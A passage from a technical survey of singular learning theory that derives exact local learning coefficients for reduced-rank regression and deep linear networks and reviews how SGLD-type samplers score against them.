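| 2 | 2 | 1 |

For true rank 0, the fibre BA = 0 has three components. The pairs with A = 0 form one and the pairs with B = 0 form another, each with dimension four and half-codimension 2. The third consists of the pairs in the fibre where neither matrix is invertible. A rank-one A has three free parameters, and a B that vanishes on its image has two, so this component has dimension five and half-codimension 3/2.

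The LLC depends on where in the fibre the network sits:

| Point of the fibre | Rank of the Hessian | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix invertible, the other zero | 4 | 2 |
| Both matrices of rank one | 3 | 3/2 |
| One matrix of rank one, the other zero | 2 | 3/2 |
| Both matrices zero | 0 | 3/2 |

In the first two rows, the LLC is half the rank of the Hessian. In the third row, K is equivalent to u² + v² + x²(y² + z²), whose coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2. The Hessian vanishes at the origin, so it only restricts the LLC to between 0 and 2. The blow-up ratios there are 2, 3/2 and 2 for k = 0, 1 and 2, and the LLC is the smallest of these, 3/2.

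For true rank 1, the determinant of BA is zero, so A or B must be singular. The pairs with A singular form one component and the pairs with B singular form another. Both have dimension four and half-codimension 2. They meet where both matrices have rank one, and near such a point K is equivalent to

u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + x²y²,

with x = 0 on one component and y = 0 on the other. The three squares contribute 3/2 and the product contributes 1/2, so λ is still 2, but the product has multiplicity 2. Away from the crossing the LLC is also 2, with m = 1. Ferry and colleagues order such pairs so that, at equal λ, the larger multiplicity counts as the smaller threshold. The crossing therefore determines the global pair, λ = 2 and m = 2.

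When the true rank is 2, both matrices are invertible. Each invertible B determines A, so the fibre is smooth and four-dimensional, and λ = 2.

A direct calculation, not taken from a published source, shows what a perfect sampler would report at rank 0. Let the inputs be uncorrelated with variance one, and give every weight a standard normal prior. Integrating e^(−bK) over B leaves the average of 1/det(I + bAAᵀ) over A, which reduces to

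Z(b) = (1/2b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s/2) arctan(bs / (2√(1 + bs))) / √(1 + bs) ds.

For large b the arctangent is close to π/2, so Z(b) falls as b^(−3/2), which confirms the coefficient. With β = 1/log n, the estimate is 1.49 for n = 1,000,000 but 1.34 for n = 500, which is about 10% low even though m = 1. At rank 1, where m = 2, multiplicity also biases the estimate.

### Exact values at every point of the fibre

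Repeating the elimination at a parameter where A has rank a and B has rank b gives the LLC there:

LLC = (aM + bN − ab)/2 + λ(M − b, N − a, H − a − b + r, 0).

The first term is half the rank of the Hessian. The second covers the directions in which K rises more slowly than quadratically. Anyone testing an estimator on this model can therefore compute the correct coefficient for a particular trained network from the ranks of its matrices, instead of relying on the global coefficient.

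The LLC can differ widely between networks that compute the same function. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives three local values for layers of M = 3 and N = 10 units on either side of two hidden units, with true rank 1, and the formula reproduces them. The LLC is 7 where only B has dropped to rank one, 21/2 where only A has, and 7 where both have. At the last of these points the Hessian has rank 12, so an estimator that only counted curved directions would give half of that, 6, instead of 7.

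The model does not, however, contain every kind of degeneracy. At each point, the LLC is half the codimension of the largest component of the fibre through that point, and the loss is flatter than quadratic only where the fibre is singular. The family therefore has no case like w₁²w₂⁴ near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, where K is flatter than quadratic all along a smooth piece of the fibre. A sampler could be accurate on every reduced-rank regression and still be wrong in such cases.

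### How the estimators scored

Watanabe tested his estimator on this model in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. He used six inputs, six outputs and a true matrix of rank 3, and generated 100 datasets of 500 examples each. For each H from 1 to 6, he sampled from the tempered posterior with the Metropolis method, which proposes random steps and rejects some of them. He discarded the first 50,000 steps, then kept the parameter from every hundredth step until he had 2,000. His estimator compared the mean loss at β = 1/log n with the mean loss at β = 1.5/log n, which he obtained by reweighting the same samples.

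| H | Exact λ | m | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9.93 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1 | 13.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 14.69 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 15.74 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 17 | 2 | 16.53 | 0.88 |

For H = 1 and 2 the model cannot represent the truth, and λ is H(M + N − H)/2, half the dimension of the set of matrices it can produce. The largest average error is 2.8%, at H = 6, where half the parameter count would be 36. Watanabe attributes the differences to terms of lower order than log n, including the log log n term when the multiplicity m is 2. The log log n term cannot explain all of them, since the estimate for H = 5 is 0.26 too low with m = 1. The two-unit network shows a similar finite-data bias. For H = 6, the estimate from a single dataset typically differs from the mean by almost twice the average error.

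Imai tested his variance-based estimator on 15 combinations of model rank and true rank, both ranging from 1 to 5. The exact values match those for six inputs and six outputs. He averaged the estimates over 100 simulated datasets, whose size he gives as 10,000 in the text and 2,000 in the table's caption. When the model had exactly the true rank, four of the five estimates were within 0.02 of the exact value, and the fifth was 17.35 instead of 17.5. All ten estimates for models with surplus hidden units were too low, by an average of 0.16 when m = 1 and 0.23 when m = 2. The worst was 14.65 instead of 15, an error of 2.3%. The estimates are in the same order as the exact values wherever the exact values differ.

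These results are good, but the conditions were favourable. The largest network had 72 parameters, and both authors used Metropolis sampling of the whole posterior, without minibatches or a localising prior. They therefore tested the formulas that connect λ to the loss more than the SGLD procedure that researchers use on trained networks. Watanabe notes that the random term in his theorem vanishes for every reduced-rank regression, so models in which it remains will give noisier estimates.

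*Dead Directions* (2026) uses the model to test a different quantity, the rate at which the Fisher information vanishes along a single direction approaching the fibre. For a network with 6 inputs, 8 hidden units and 4 outputs, five runs along a controlled path gave an exponent of 1.96 ± 0.07. This corresponds to a directional coefficient of 0.253, close to the predicted 0.25. The paths that training actually took gave only the number of degenerate directions, not these exponents.

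### Choosing the rank with exact coefficients

Statisticians had a use for the exact values before anyone estimated λ in large networks. They often have to choose the rank from data, and the usual Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges every model half its dimension times log n. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, list what the charge should be with 5 responses (outputs) and 3 covariates (inputs):

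| Rank the model allows | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | | |
| 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

The multiplicity is 1 in every case except a rank-3 model with true rank 0, where it is 2. All ten coefficients and multiplicities agree with the theorem. λ rises along each row, which is an instance of the rule in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that the coefficient is lower when the truth is simpler. BIC's penalty always uses the last entry in the row, so it penalises models with surplus rank too heavily. Drton and Plummer attribute BIC's tendency to choose ranks that were too small in simulations to this.

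The correct penalty depends on the true rank, which is what the statistician is trying to find. Estimating the true matrix first does not help, because noise gives the estimate the highest rank the model allows. The penalty is then the last entry in the row, which is the BIC penalty. Watanabe describes an earlier two-step method by Drton, which uses BIC to choose a provisional rank, then chooses again using the coefficients that would apply if that rank were true, and repeats until the choice stops changing.

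Drton and Plummer avoid committing to one rank. For a model of rank i and a true rank j, let

L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij).

Drton and Plummer average L_ij over all j up to i, weighting each j by the marginal likelihood e^(−F_n) of the rank-j model, where F_n is its free energy. These marginal likelihoods are unknown, so they replace them with the approximations they are trying to calculate. This gives a system of equations, which they solve from the smallest model upwards. The average for the rank-0 model has only one term. Each larger model gives a quadratic equation with exactly one positive root, and the logarithm of that root is the singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC.

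With only ranks 0 and 1 to choose from, the equation for the rank-1 model is

x² + (L₀₀ − L₁₁)x − L₁₀L₀₀ = 0.

If the true rank is 0, both models fit about equally well, L₁₁ is negligible and x is close to L₁₀, so the penalty is (3/2) log n. If the true rank is 1, the rank-0 model fits so badly that L₀₀ is negligible, x is close to L₁₁ and the penalty is (7/2) log n. With 100 observations these penalties are 6.9 and 16.1, while BIC's is 16.1 in both cases. Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC's penalty approaches the correct one in large samples for every model that contains the true distribution.

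Imai used the same criterion to test whether errors in estimated coefficients matter in practice. He replaced the exact λ's in sBIC with his estimates and ran 200 simulations at each of the sample sizes 10, 20 and 50. The two versions were about equally good at selecting the rank, and both did better than WBIC.

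## Deep linear networks: the exact values

A deep linear network (DLN) multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them:

y = W_N W_(N−1) ⋯ W₁ x + noise.

The noise is again Gaussian with variance one. With one matrix this is ordinary linear regression, and with two it is reduced-rank regression. More matrices add no new functions, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix, but they make the fibre's shape more complicated. In 2024 Aoyagi published the learning coefficient for any number of layers. According to Lau and colleagues, this made DLNs the most realistic models with known coefficients.

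### The theorem for any depth

A network with N weight matrices has N + 1 layers of units, counting the inputs and outputs. Let w₀, …, w_N be their widths, and let the true function be a matrix B of rank r that the network can represent. The excess width of layer s is Δ_s = w_s − r, the number of units beyond the r that the true function requires.

The theorem selects ℓ + 1 of these layers. Let S be the sum of the selected excess widths and Q the sum of their squares. The selection must meet three conditions:

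1. Every selected excess width is smaller than every unselected one.
2. ℓΔ_s ≤ S for every selected layer.
3. ℓΔ_s > S for every unselected layer.

Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. Then

λ = [r(w₀ + w_N) − r²]/2 + [a(ℓ − a) + S² − ℓQ]/(4ℓ),

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The conditions select the narrow layers. An unselected hidden layer is wide enough that adding units to it does not change λ. The selection procedure starts with the two smallest excess widths and keeps adding the next smallest as long as it is at most S/ℓ, updating S and ℓ after each addition.

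For example, suppose the target is zero and the widths are 3, 3, 4 and 10. For the first two layers, S/ℓ = 6, so we add the layer of width 4. Now S/ℓ = 5, so we leave out the layer of width 10. With S = 10, Q = 34, ℓ = 2 and a = 2, the formula gives λ = (0 + 100 − 68)/8 = 4.

Hitchcock and Hoogland restate the theorem with a weaker third condition, which only the widest unselected layer has to meet. In this example, their version also allows the selection 3, 3, which gives the wrong value of 9/2. This doesn't affect their experiments, because the layers within each of their networks have equal widths, so the theorem selects every layer.

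For two matrices, the formula reproduces the values for reduced-rank regression, including the multiplicities. Aoyagi shows that adding a bias vector to every layer raises λ by half the number of outputs and leaves m unchanged.

### Width three at increasing depth

The table applies the formula to networks in which every layer has three units and the target is zero. The theorem selects all the layers, so ℓ = N.

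| Weight matrices | Parameters | S | Q | a | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 1 | (0 + 36 − 18)/4 = 9/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 27 | 1 | (1 + 81 − 54)/8 = 7/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 12 | 36 | 3 | (0 + 144 − 108)/12 = 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 36 | 15 | 45 | 3 | (3 + 225 − 180)/16 = 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 45 | 18 | 54 | 3 | (6 + 324 − 270)/20 = 3 | 7 |

The parameter count grows fivefold while λ falls by a third and then stops changing. The same happens at any common width w once there are at least w matrices. In that case S = (N + 1)w and Q = (N + 1)w². The ratio S/N = w + w/N is above w and at most w + 1, so M = w + 1 and a = w. Substituting these gives

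λ = [w(N − w) + (N + 1)²w² − N(N + 1)w²]/(4N) = w(w + 1)/4,

m = w(N − w) + 1.

Beyond this depth, each additional matrix adds w² parameters and raises the multiplicity by w, but does not change λ. In wide networks, most of the decrease in λ comes from the first few matrices. At width 1,000, λ is 500,000 for one matrix, 375,000 for two and 275,000 for ten, and it reaches 250,250 at a thousand, where it stays.

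Aoyagi gives this decline as one of the theoretical reasons why depth helps, since the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction is λ/n. However, the decline depends on the target's rank. At width three, λ for a target of rank 1 falls from 9/2 with one matrix to 4 with two or more. For targets of rank 2 or 3, λ is 9/2 at every depth.

The growing multiplicity matters for testing estimators because it biases them when data are finite. The simplest example is a network of width one with a zero target, where K is proportional to the square of the product of the N weights, λ = 1/2 and m = N. With five weights, K equal to the squared product, and a flat prior between −1 and 1 on each weight, perfect sampling at n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n would give an estimate of 0.22 instead of 0.5. This figure comes from direct integration, not from a published source.

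For networks of width one, measuring along a single line can give the wrong coefficient. If all N weights shrink to zero together, K falls as the 2N-th power of their size, so the coefficient along that line is only 1/(2N) rather than the correct 1/2. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes a method that starts from such one-dimensional measurements and recovers 1/2 by grouping them. For wide DLNs, the method gives only a range that contains Aoyagi's value.

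### Orbits and rank patterns

The theorem gives only the global coefficient. Calculating the LLC at other parameters requires describing the fibre near each of its points. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) use changes of basis to build such a description in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*.

A change of basis replaces each W_i with P_i W_i P_(i−1)⁻¹, where the P's are invertible matrices. The parameters that such changes can turn into one another form an orbit. Changing basis in the hidden layers does not affect the network's function, while changing it at the inputs and outputs replaces B with another matrix of the same rank. Neither kind of change alters the LLC, so it has to be calculated only once per orbit.

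There are only finitely many orbits, and the ranks of products of consecutive matrices distinguish them. For i < j, let r_ij be the rank of W_j ⋯ W_(i+1), and let r_ii be the width of layer i. These numbers form the rank pattern. Two parameters lie in the same orbit exactly when they have the same rank pattern.

A Kostant partition contains the same information and is easier to picture. In suitable bases, every weight matrix consists of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each unit then passes its value to at most one unit in the next layer, and the network splits into separate signals. The Kostant partition lists the number m_ij of signals that start at layer i and end at layer j. The ranks determine it, because r_ij is the number of signals present in both layer i and layer j. Of these, r_ij − r_(i−1,j) start at layer i, and r_(i,j+1) − r_(i−1,j+1) of those continue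 past layer j. Subtracting the second number from the first gives m_ij. Any r outside the table counts as zero.

The codimension of an orbit is the number of independent directions that lead out of it. It equals the number of ordered pairs of signals in which the second signal starts in a later layer than the first, starts at most one layer after the first ends, and ends in a later layer than the first.

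Suppose there are three matrices of width three, and one signal from the inputs ends at each of layers 0, 1 and 2. In each case, a new signal starts in the next layer and continues to the outputs. The input signals that end at layers 0, 1 and 2 form one, two and three such pairs respectively, so the codimension is 6, twice the λ in the table.

### Where the signals break

This picture also explains why λ stops falling. When the target is zero, no signal can get from the inputs to the outputs. The fibre's components correspond to its maximal rank patterns. A rank pattern is maximal if no other pattern in the fibre is at least as large in every entry.

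If all widths are equal, a maximal pattern consists of w chains from input to output, each broken exactly once. If a chain had two breaks, repairing one of them would raise some ranks and the network would still compute zero, so the pattern would not be maximal. Let e_k be the number of breaks at matrix W_k. The e's add up to w, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula for the codimension of the component reduces to

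½(w² + e₁² + … + e_N²).

The codimension is smallest when the breaks are spread evenly across the matrices. With w = 3, a single matrix must contain all three breaks, so the codimension is ½(9 + 9) = 9. Two matrices can split the breaks 2 and 1, which gives 7, and three matrices can have one each, which gives 6. A fourth matrix can't lower it further, because each break is already in a separate matrix. Each λ in the table is half the corresponding codimension.

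However, extra matrices increase the number of ways to place the breaks. With five matrices, there are ten ways to choose the three that contain a break, so the fibre has ten components of the largest dimension. The multiplicity is 7, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between it and the number of components. Their statement of the multiplicity omits the final + 1 in Aoyagi's formula, so it would give 0 for three matrices of width three, but a multiplicity must be at least 1.

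For unequal widths, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi solve a similar minimisation problem. They find that rearranging the widths changes neither the codimension for a zero target nor the number of largest components. For example, widths 2, 3, 2 give 12 parameters and a fibre with two components, while widths 2, 2, 3 give 10 parameters and a fibre with three. In both cases λ = 2 and two components have the largest dimension. Koncki and Rimányi (2025), in *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero*, describe the largest components explicitly for widths in any order, and regard describing all the components as a much more ambitious problem.

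### The LLC at any point

Small changes to a parameter can raise the ranks of its products but cannot lower them. The components that pass through a parameter are therefore the ones whose maximal rank patterns are at least as large as its own in every entry. For equal widths, Hitchcock and Hoogland give the LLC as

LLC = ½[r(2w − r) + c],

where c is the smallest codimension among the orbits with those maximal patterns.

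Counting breaks turns this into a small minimisation problem. The formula becomes

LLC = r(2w − r)/2 + ¼[(w − r)² + e₁² + … + e_N²],

with the e's chosen to make the sum of squares as small as possible. They must add up to w − r, and no run of consecutive matrices may contain more breaks than w minus the rank of its product. This version does not come from a published source, but it follows from Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's description of the components.

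For example, a network may have three 3 × 3 matrices and a zero target. If only W₁ is invertible, it has no breaks, so all three breaks must be in W₂ and W₃, and the LLC is 7/2, as in a network with two matrices. If W₁ and W₂ are both invertible, all three breaks are in W₃ and the LLC is 9/2.

The ranks of the individual matrices do not always determine the LLC. Suppose W₁ and W₂ have rank 2 and W₃ is zero. If W₂W₁ has rank 1, each matrix can have one break and the LLC is 3. If W₂W₁ has rank 2, the first two matrices can have only one break in total, so W₃ has two, the sum of squares is 5, and the LLC is 7/2.

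### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland test samplers on two kinds of parameter in networks of equal width. Special parameters are the most degenerate points of the fibre. At these points, every product of consecutive matrices has rank r, the lowest rank that allows the network to compute B. In suitable bases, each matrix has r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. When the target is zero, every weight is zero.

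All components of the fibre meet at a special parameter, so the LLC there equals the global coefficient, which Aoyagi's formula gives. With at least two matrices, the Hessian at a special parameter has rank r(2w − r), and half of this rank is the first term of the formula. The second term comes entirely from directions in which K is flatter than quadratic.

A network of ten 100 × 100 matrices has 100,000 parameters. For a target of rank 20, the first term is 1,800 and the second is 1,760, so λ = 3,560. The Hessian alone only places the LLC between 1,800 and 25,900. An accurate estimate at such a point is therefore evidence that the sampler has handled the flat directions as well as the curved ones.

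Generic parameters can have other rank patterns. To generate one, Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a rank between 1 and w for each matrix, place that many ones on its diagonal, and shuffle its rows and columns. They start again if the product of all the matrices is zero. The name is slightly misleading, because "generic" in geometry means typical and this procedure can also produce special parameters. On average, though, its parameters are less degenerate.

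They then apply a random change of basis to both kinds, which makes the weights look less artificial without changing the LLC. They keep the singular values of each change-of-basis matrix between about 0.61 and 1.65 so that the weights stay numerically manageable.

The special parameters come from networks with up to about 100 million parameters, but the generic ones come only from networks with up to about 10,000. To calculate the generic values, Hitchcock and Hoogland use an integer-optimisation program that finds one maximal rank pattern above the parameter's own, then repeatedly searches for another that the patterns already found do not cover, until none is left. Each search is manageable, but the number of patterns grows too quickly for the method to be practical on larger networks.

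When all widths equal w, the number of maximal patterns in the fibre is the number of ways to distribute w − r breaks among N matrices. With a zero target, there are 316,251 patterns for five matrices of width 50 and more than 10²⁵ for ten matrices of width 3,000. Minimising over breaks involves only N unknowns and doesn't require listing the patterns, so it should make generic tests possible in much larger networks.

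### Half the codimension, and what it leaves untested

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the global coefficient of every DLN is half the codimension of its fibre. They calculate the codimension independently and show that it is twice Aoyagi's λ, so their proof depends on her theorem. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on the coefficient. They call DLNs "mildly singular" because a DLN's coefficient always equals this bound.

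They expected the same equality to hold locally, with the LLC equal to half the codimension of the fibre near each point, but left the proof for later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local formula for equal widths as a theorem but do not prove it. Their values for special parameters still hold, because they rely only on the global theorem.

Two short arguments, not taken from a published source, also support most of the generic values. First, at a typical point of any component in an equal-width network, the rank of the Hessian equals the component's codimension, so K is quadratic in every direction that leaves the fibre and the LLC is half the codimension. Second, at any point on a component of the largest dimension, the LLC is at least the global coefficient and at most half the component's codimension. These bounds are equal, so they determine the LLC.

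The remaining points are those where smaller components intersect outside the largest ones. One is the example with LLC 7/2, where W₁, W₂ and W₂W₁ all have rank 2 and W₃ is zero. Near it, K is equivalent to six squares plus x²y²(u² + v² + t²), where x and y are the determinants of W₁ and W₂. The squares contribute 3 to the LLC and the product contributes 1/2, which confirms the value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that DLNs do not contain every degree of degeneracy a learning model can have, and that extrapolations from them must allow for this. Adding matrices raises the polynomial degree of K, which is 2N for N matrices, but never brings the LLC below half the local codimension. Like reduced-rank regression, DLNs therefore include no case such as K = w₁²w₂⁴ near w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0. A method that measured only the dimension of the fibre would be correct for every DLN but would return twice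 the true value in that case. Detecting this error requires models whose coefficients can fall below half the codimension, such as Gaussian mixtures and small tanh networks.

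## Deep linear networks: how samplers score

Researchers have run two rounds of tests on deep linear networks (DLNs). The first compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's global coefficient in networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the two appeared to agree very well. In the second, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared estimates from five samplers with the exact LLC at the point where each chain started. Plain SGLD did less well in this round, and the best sampler depended on the size of the network and on how degenerate the starting point was.

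### The first tests at scale

Lau and colleagues introduced their estimator in 2023 and checked it against exact values only in toy models with two parameters. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), Furman and Lau generated random DLNs in six size classes. They drew each network's number of weight matrices and layer widths at random, and its weights from a standard normal distribution. They then reduced the rank of each matrix to a random value with probability 1/2. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the network's own outputs served as noiseless labels. The chains started at the true weights, with γ = 1 and batches of 500.

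| Parameters (approx.) | Weight matrices | Widths | Step size | Steps | Data points | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10 thousand | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100 thousand | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
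| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely in every class, including when the chains started at weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training. In that case, though, the baseline loss came from the training data. Lau and colleagues include the same experiments in the later version of their paper, where they plot the relative errors for each class but give no averages.

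The last column gives reason for caution about large networks. Some chains diverged, and the plots leave them out. Lau and colleagues count 600 runs in total, including failures. That total is consistent with 100 runs per class, which would mean that 46 chains failed in the largest class. Furman and Lau tuned the step size once per class rather than for each network, and some networks had low acceptance probabilities.

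These DLNs were too large for a sampler that uses full gradients, so the comparison between SGLD and the Metropolis-corrected sampler MALA comes only from the small ReLU network. The two methods agreed there, and SGLD needed much less compute on large datasets.

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training, in DLNs with five inputs and five outputs. When networks like these start from small weights, they learn the target one rank at a time, and the loss falls in steps. At each checkpoint, Furman and Lau relabelled the data with the network's current outputs, so that its weights were a global minimum. The estimate rose each time the loss dropped.

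The exact LLC, however, doesn't rise. Matrices that start out random have full rank in practice, so the fibre near them is smooth with codimension 25, and the LLC is 12.5 at every checkpoint if the hidden layers have at least five units. The estimate is lower early in training because some singular values of the network's matrix are still tiny. The loss is then so flat in the corresponding directions that a chain of 100 steps moves along them as if the loss were constant. The estimator was therefore tracking the network's approximate rank, which is useful to know but is not the learning coefficient.

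### The comparison with the global coefficient

The first tests have a design flaw. Each chain estimated the LLC at a random point of the fibre, but the plot compared these estimates with the exact global coefficient. Furman and Lau acknowledge the mismatch and say they expected the two values to be close. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the global coefficient is only a lower bound on the LLC at such a point.

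The formula that counts breaks shows how far the LLC can be from the global coefficient. Take three 100 × 100 matrices, one of rank 20 and two invertible. All 80 breaks must be in the matrix of rank 20, so the LLC is 5,000. The global coefficient for a target of rank 20 is only 3,933.5, because in that case the breaks can be spread over all three matrices. The plot would therefore show a perfect estimate of the LLC as 27% too high, and an estimate 21% too low as correct.

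The gap is often smaller. If a second matrix has rank 60 and is otherwise random, the LLC is 4,200, only 7% above the global value. If no matrix has had its rank reduced, there is no gap. But the bias in the comparison always has the same sign, opposite to the error from running SGLD chains that are too short. Some of the good agreement may therefore have come from these two errors cancelling.

### A benchmark with known local values

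Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this problem by starting each chain at a point whose LLC they could calculate. Their special parameters are the most degenerate points of the fibre, and their generic parameters have randomly chosen matrix ranks. They drew the depth and the common width of each network from these ranges:

| Class | Weight matrices | Width | Kind of parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10K | 2–5 | 5–50 | special and generic |
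| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | special |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | special |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | special |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | special |

For special parameters, the rank of the target was drawn uniformly between zero and half the width. Each experiment ran one chain on each of 100 networks. The chains ran for 50,000 steps on a million data points, with batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, and the estimates used only the last tenth of each chain. Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the experiments for every sampler over a range of step sizes.

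The baseline was the loss on the first minibatch instead of the full dataset. This saves little computation and can make the estimate badly wrong when labels are noisy. In a network of width 50, label noise of variance one would cause a random error in the baseline that typically shifts the estimate by about 32,000, while the true LLC is at most 1,250. The noise in the experiments must have been far smaller, so the benchmark, like the first tests, provides little evidence about data with substantial label noise.

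### The five samplers

The first sampler is plain SGLD. The second, RMSPropSGLD, gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient g_i² for parameter i and uses

ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a),

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The variance of the added noise changes with the step size. Statisticians call this kind of rescaling preconditioning. Parameters with large gradients take smaller steps, and parameters with small gradients take larger ones.

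A quadratic direction with curvature h shows why this helps. Under plain SGLD, a chain settles in that direction at a rate proportional to h, and the typical gradient after it settles is proportional to √h. If a is negligible and the minibatch noise is small, dividing the step size by the typical gradient makes the rate proportional to √h instead. When the largest curvature is 10,000 times the smallest, this reduces the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates from 10,000 to 100, so a single step size can suit many more directions.

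AdamSGLD, the third sampler, uses the same rescaling and also replaces the gradient with a running average of recent gradients. The other two samplers give the parameters momentum. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) treats the parameters as a particle that rolls over the loss surface with constant friction and random kicks. The stochastic gradient Nosé-Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts the friction to keep the particle's average kinetic energy at the right level.

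The printed pseudocode for SGHMC and SGNHT halves the gradient term but not the noise, which seems to be a mistake. In a quadratic direction, a converged chain with small steps would have twice the intended variance, and the estimate would be 2λ. Both samplers scored well, so either the code differs from the pseudocode or some other error cancelled the factor of two.

The first round of tests had already used preconditioning. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by the same constant leaves the function and the LLC unchanged. Furman and Lau varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate did not change either. However, they had set the preconditioner by hand to match the constant, whereas an adaptive method such as RMSProp has to find the scales itself. With a matching preconditioner, the chain for the rescaled network is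 the original chain in new coordinates, apart from the effect of the localising prior, so the result was almost guaranteed.

### Scores at the most degenerate points

At special parameters in the 10M class, every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Among settings where fewer than 10% of runs failed, these two also had the best combinations of low average error and low spread.

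The other classes showed the same pattern with different margins. At 100M the adaptive samplers were still the best, but by less than at 10M. At 100K the ranking was less clear, and Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the scale of the problem.

They recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because it fails more visibly. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum, and its loss record shows large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss record shows no obvious sign of trouble.

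In the larger classes, the adaptive samplers also preserved the order of the true coefficients over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small for accurate estimates.

But the order test is fairly easy. In the 10M class, the exact coefficients run from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, mostly because the widths vary, so sorting the networks by width would order more than 90% of pairs correctly without any sampling. Comparing two checkpoints of one network is harder, because they have the same width and their coefficients may differ by only a few per cent. A fairer test would compare points of known LLC within one architecture, which the generic parameters make possible.

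### Small networks and generic points

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared special and generic parameters in the 10K class. For each sampler, they used the step size with the best average accuracy, which they could identify only because they knew the exact learning coefficients. The results therefore show each sampler close to its best.

| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
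| SGLD | too low, high spread | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | at most slightly too high | consistently too high, lower spread |
| AdamSGLD | at most slightly too high | consistently too high, lower spread |
| SGHMC | accurate | accurate, lower spread |
| SGNHT | accurate | accurate, lower spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall, reversing the ranking from the large networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates at generic points. They also can't tell whether the overestimates persist in larger networks, because their method for calculating generic values does not scale. A trained network may not be at one of the most degenerate points of its fibre, so this is a serious gap in the case for RMSPropSGLD, which minimising over breaks could close.

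The low estimates from SGLD at special points are easier to understand. A larger step size did not fix them and mainly made more chains diverge. An extreme case from the 10M class shows how both problems can arise. Suppose that 20 matrices of width 500 are all zero and so is the target, which gives an exact coefficient of 65,625. The loss is almost perfectly flat near this point, so at first the chain spreads as if there were no loss at all. After t steps of size ε, each weight has variance εt. For inputs of variance one, the average squared error is then

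500 × (500εt)²⁰.

With Furman and Lau's settings for this class, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps, 500εt is 0.5. The estimate, which is the error multiplied by nβ, would be about 35 instead of 65,625. If the chain kept spreading freely, the estimate would reach the right value after about 73,000 steps and be more than 500 times too high after 100,000. In reality the gradient pushes back before then, but it grows so abruptly at the edge of a wide flat region that a chain with large steps can overshoot.

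### Why convergence theorems do not apply

Theorems that guarantee the convergence of SGLD usually assume that the gradient of the log-density is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant α, the gradients at any two points differ by at most α times the distance between the points. Such a gradient can grow at most linearly far from the origin. Other theorems assume a different limit on growth, which has the same consequence here.

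DLNs violate these conditions. Each entry of the product of N matrices is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, so the squared error has degree 2N unless its leading terms cancel. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this happens with probability zero when the inputs have a continuous distribution. The gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1 and grows faster than linearly when N is at least 2. The theorems do apply to a single matrix, but that model is regular and has no degeneracy to measure.

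There are also negative results. Martin Hutzenthaler and colleagues proved in 2011 that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. The case K = w⁴ shows how. Without noise and without the prior, one step changes w to

w(1 − 2εnβw²).

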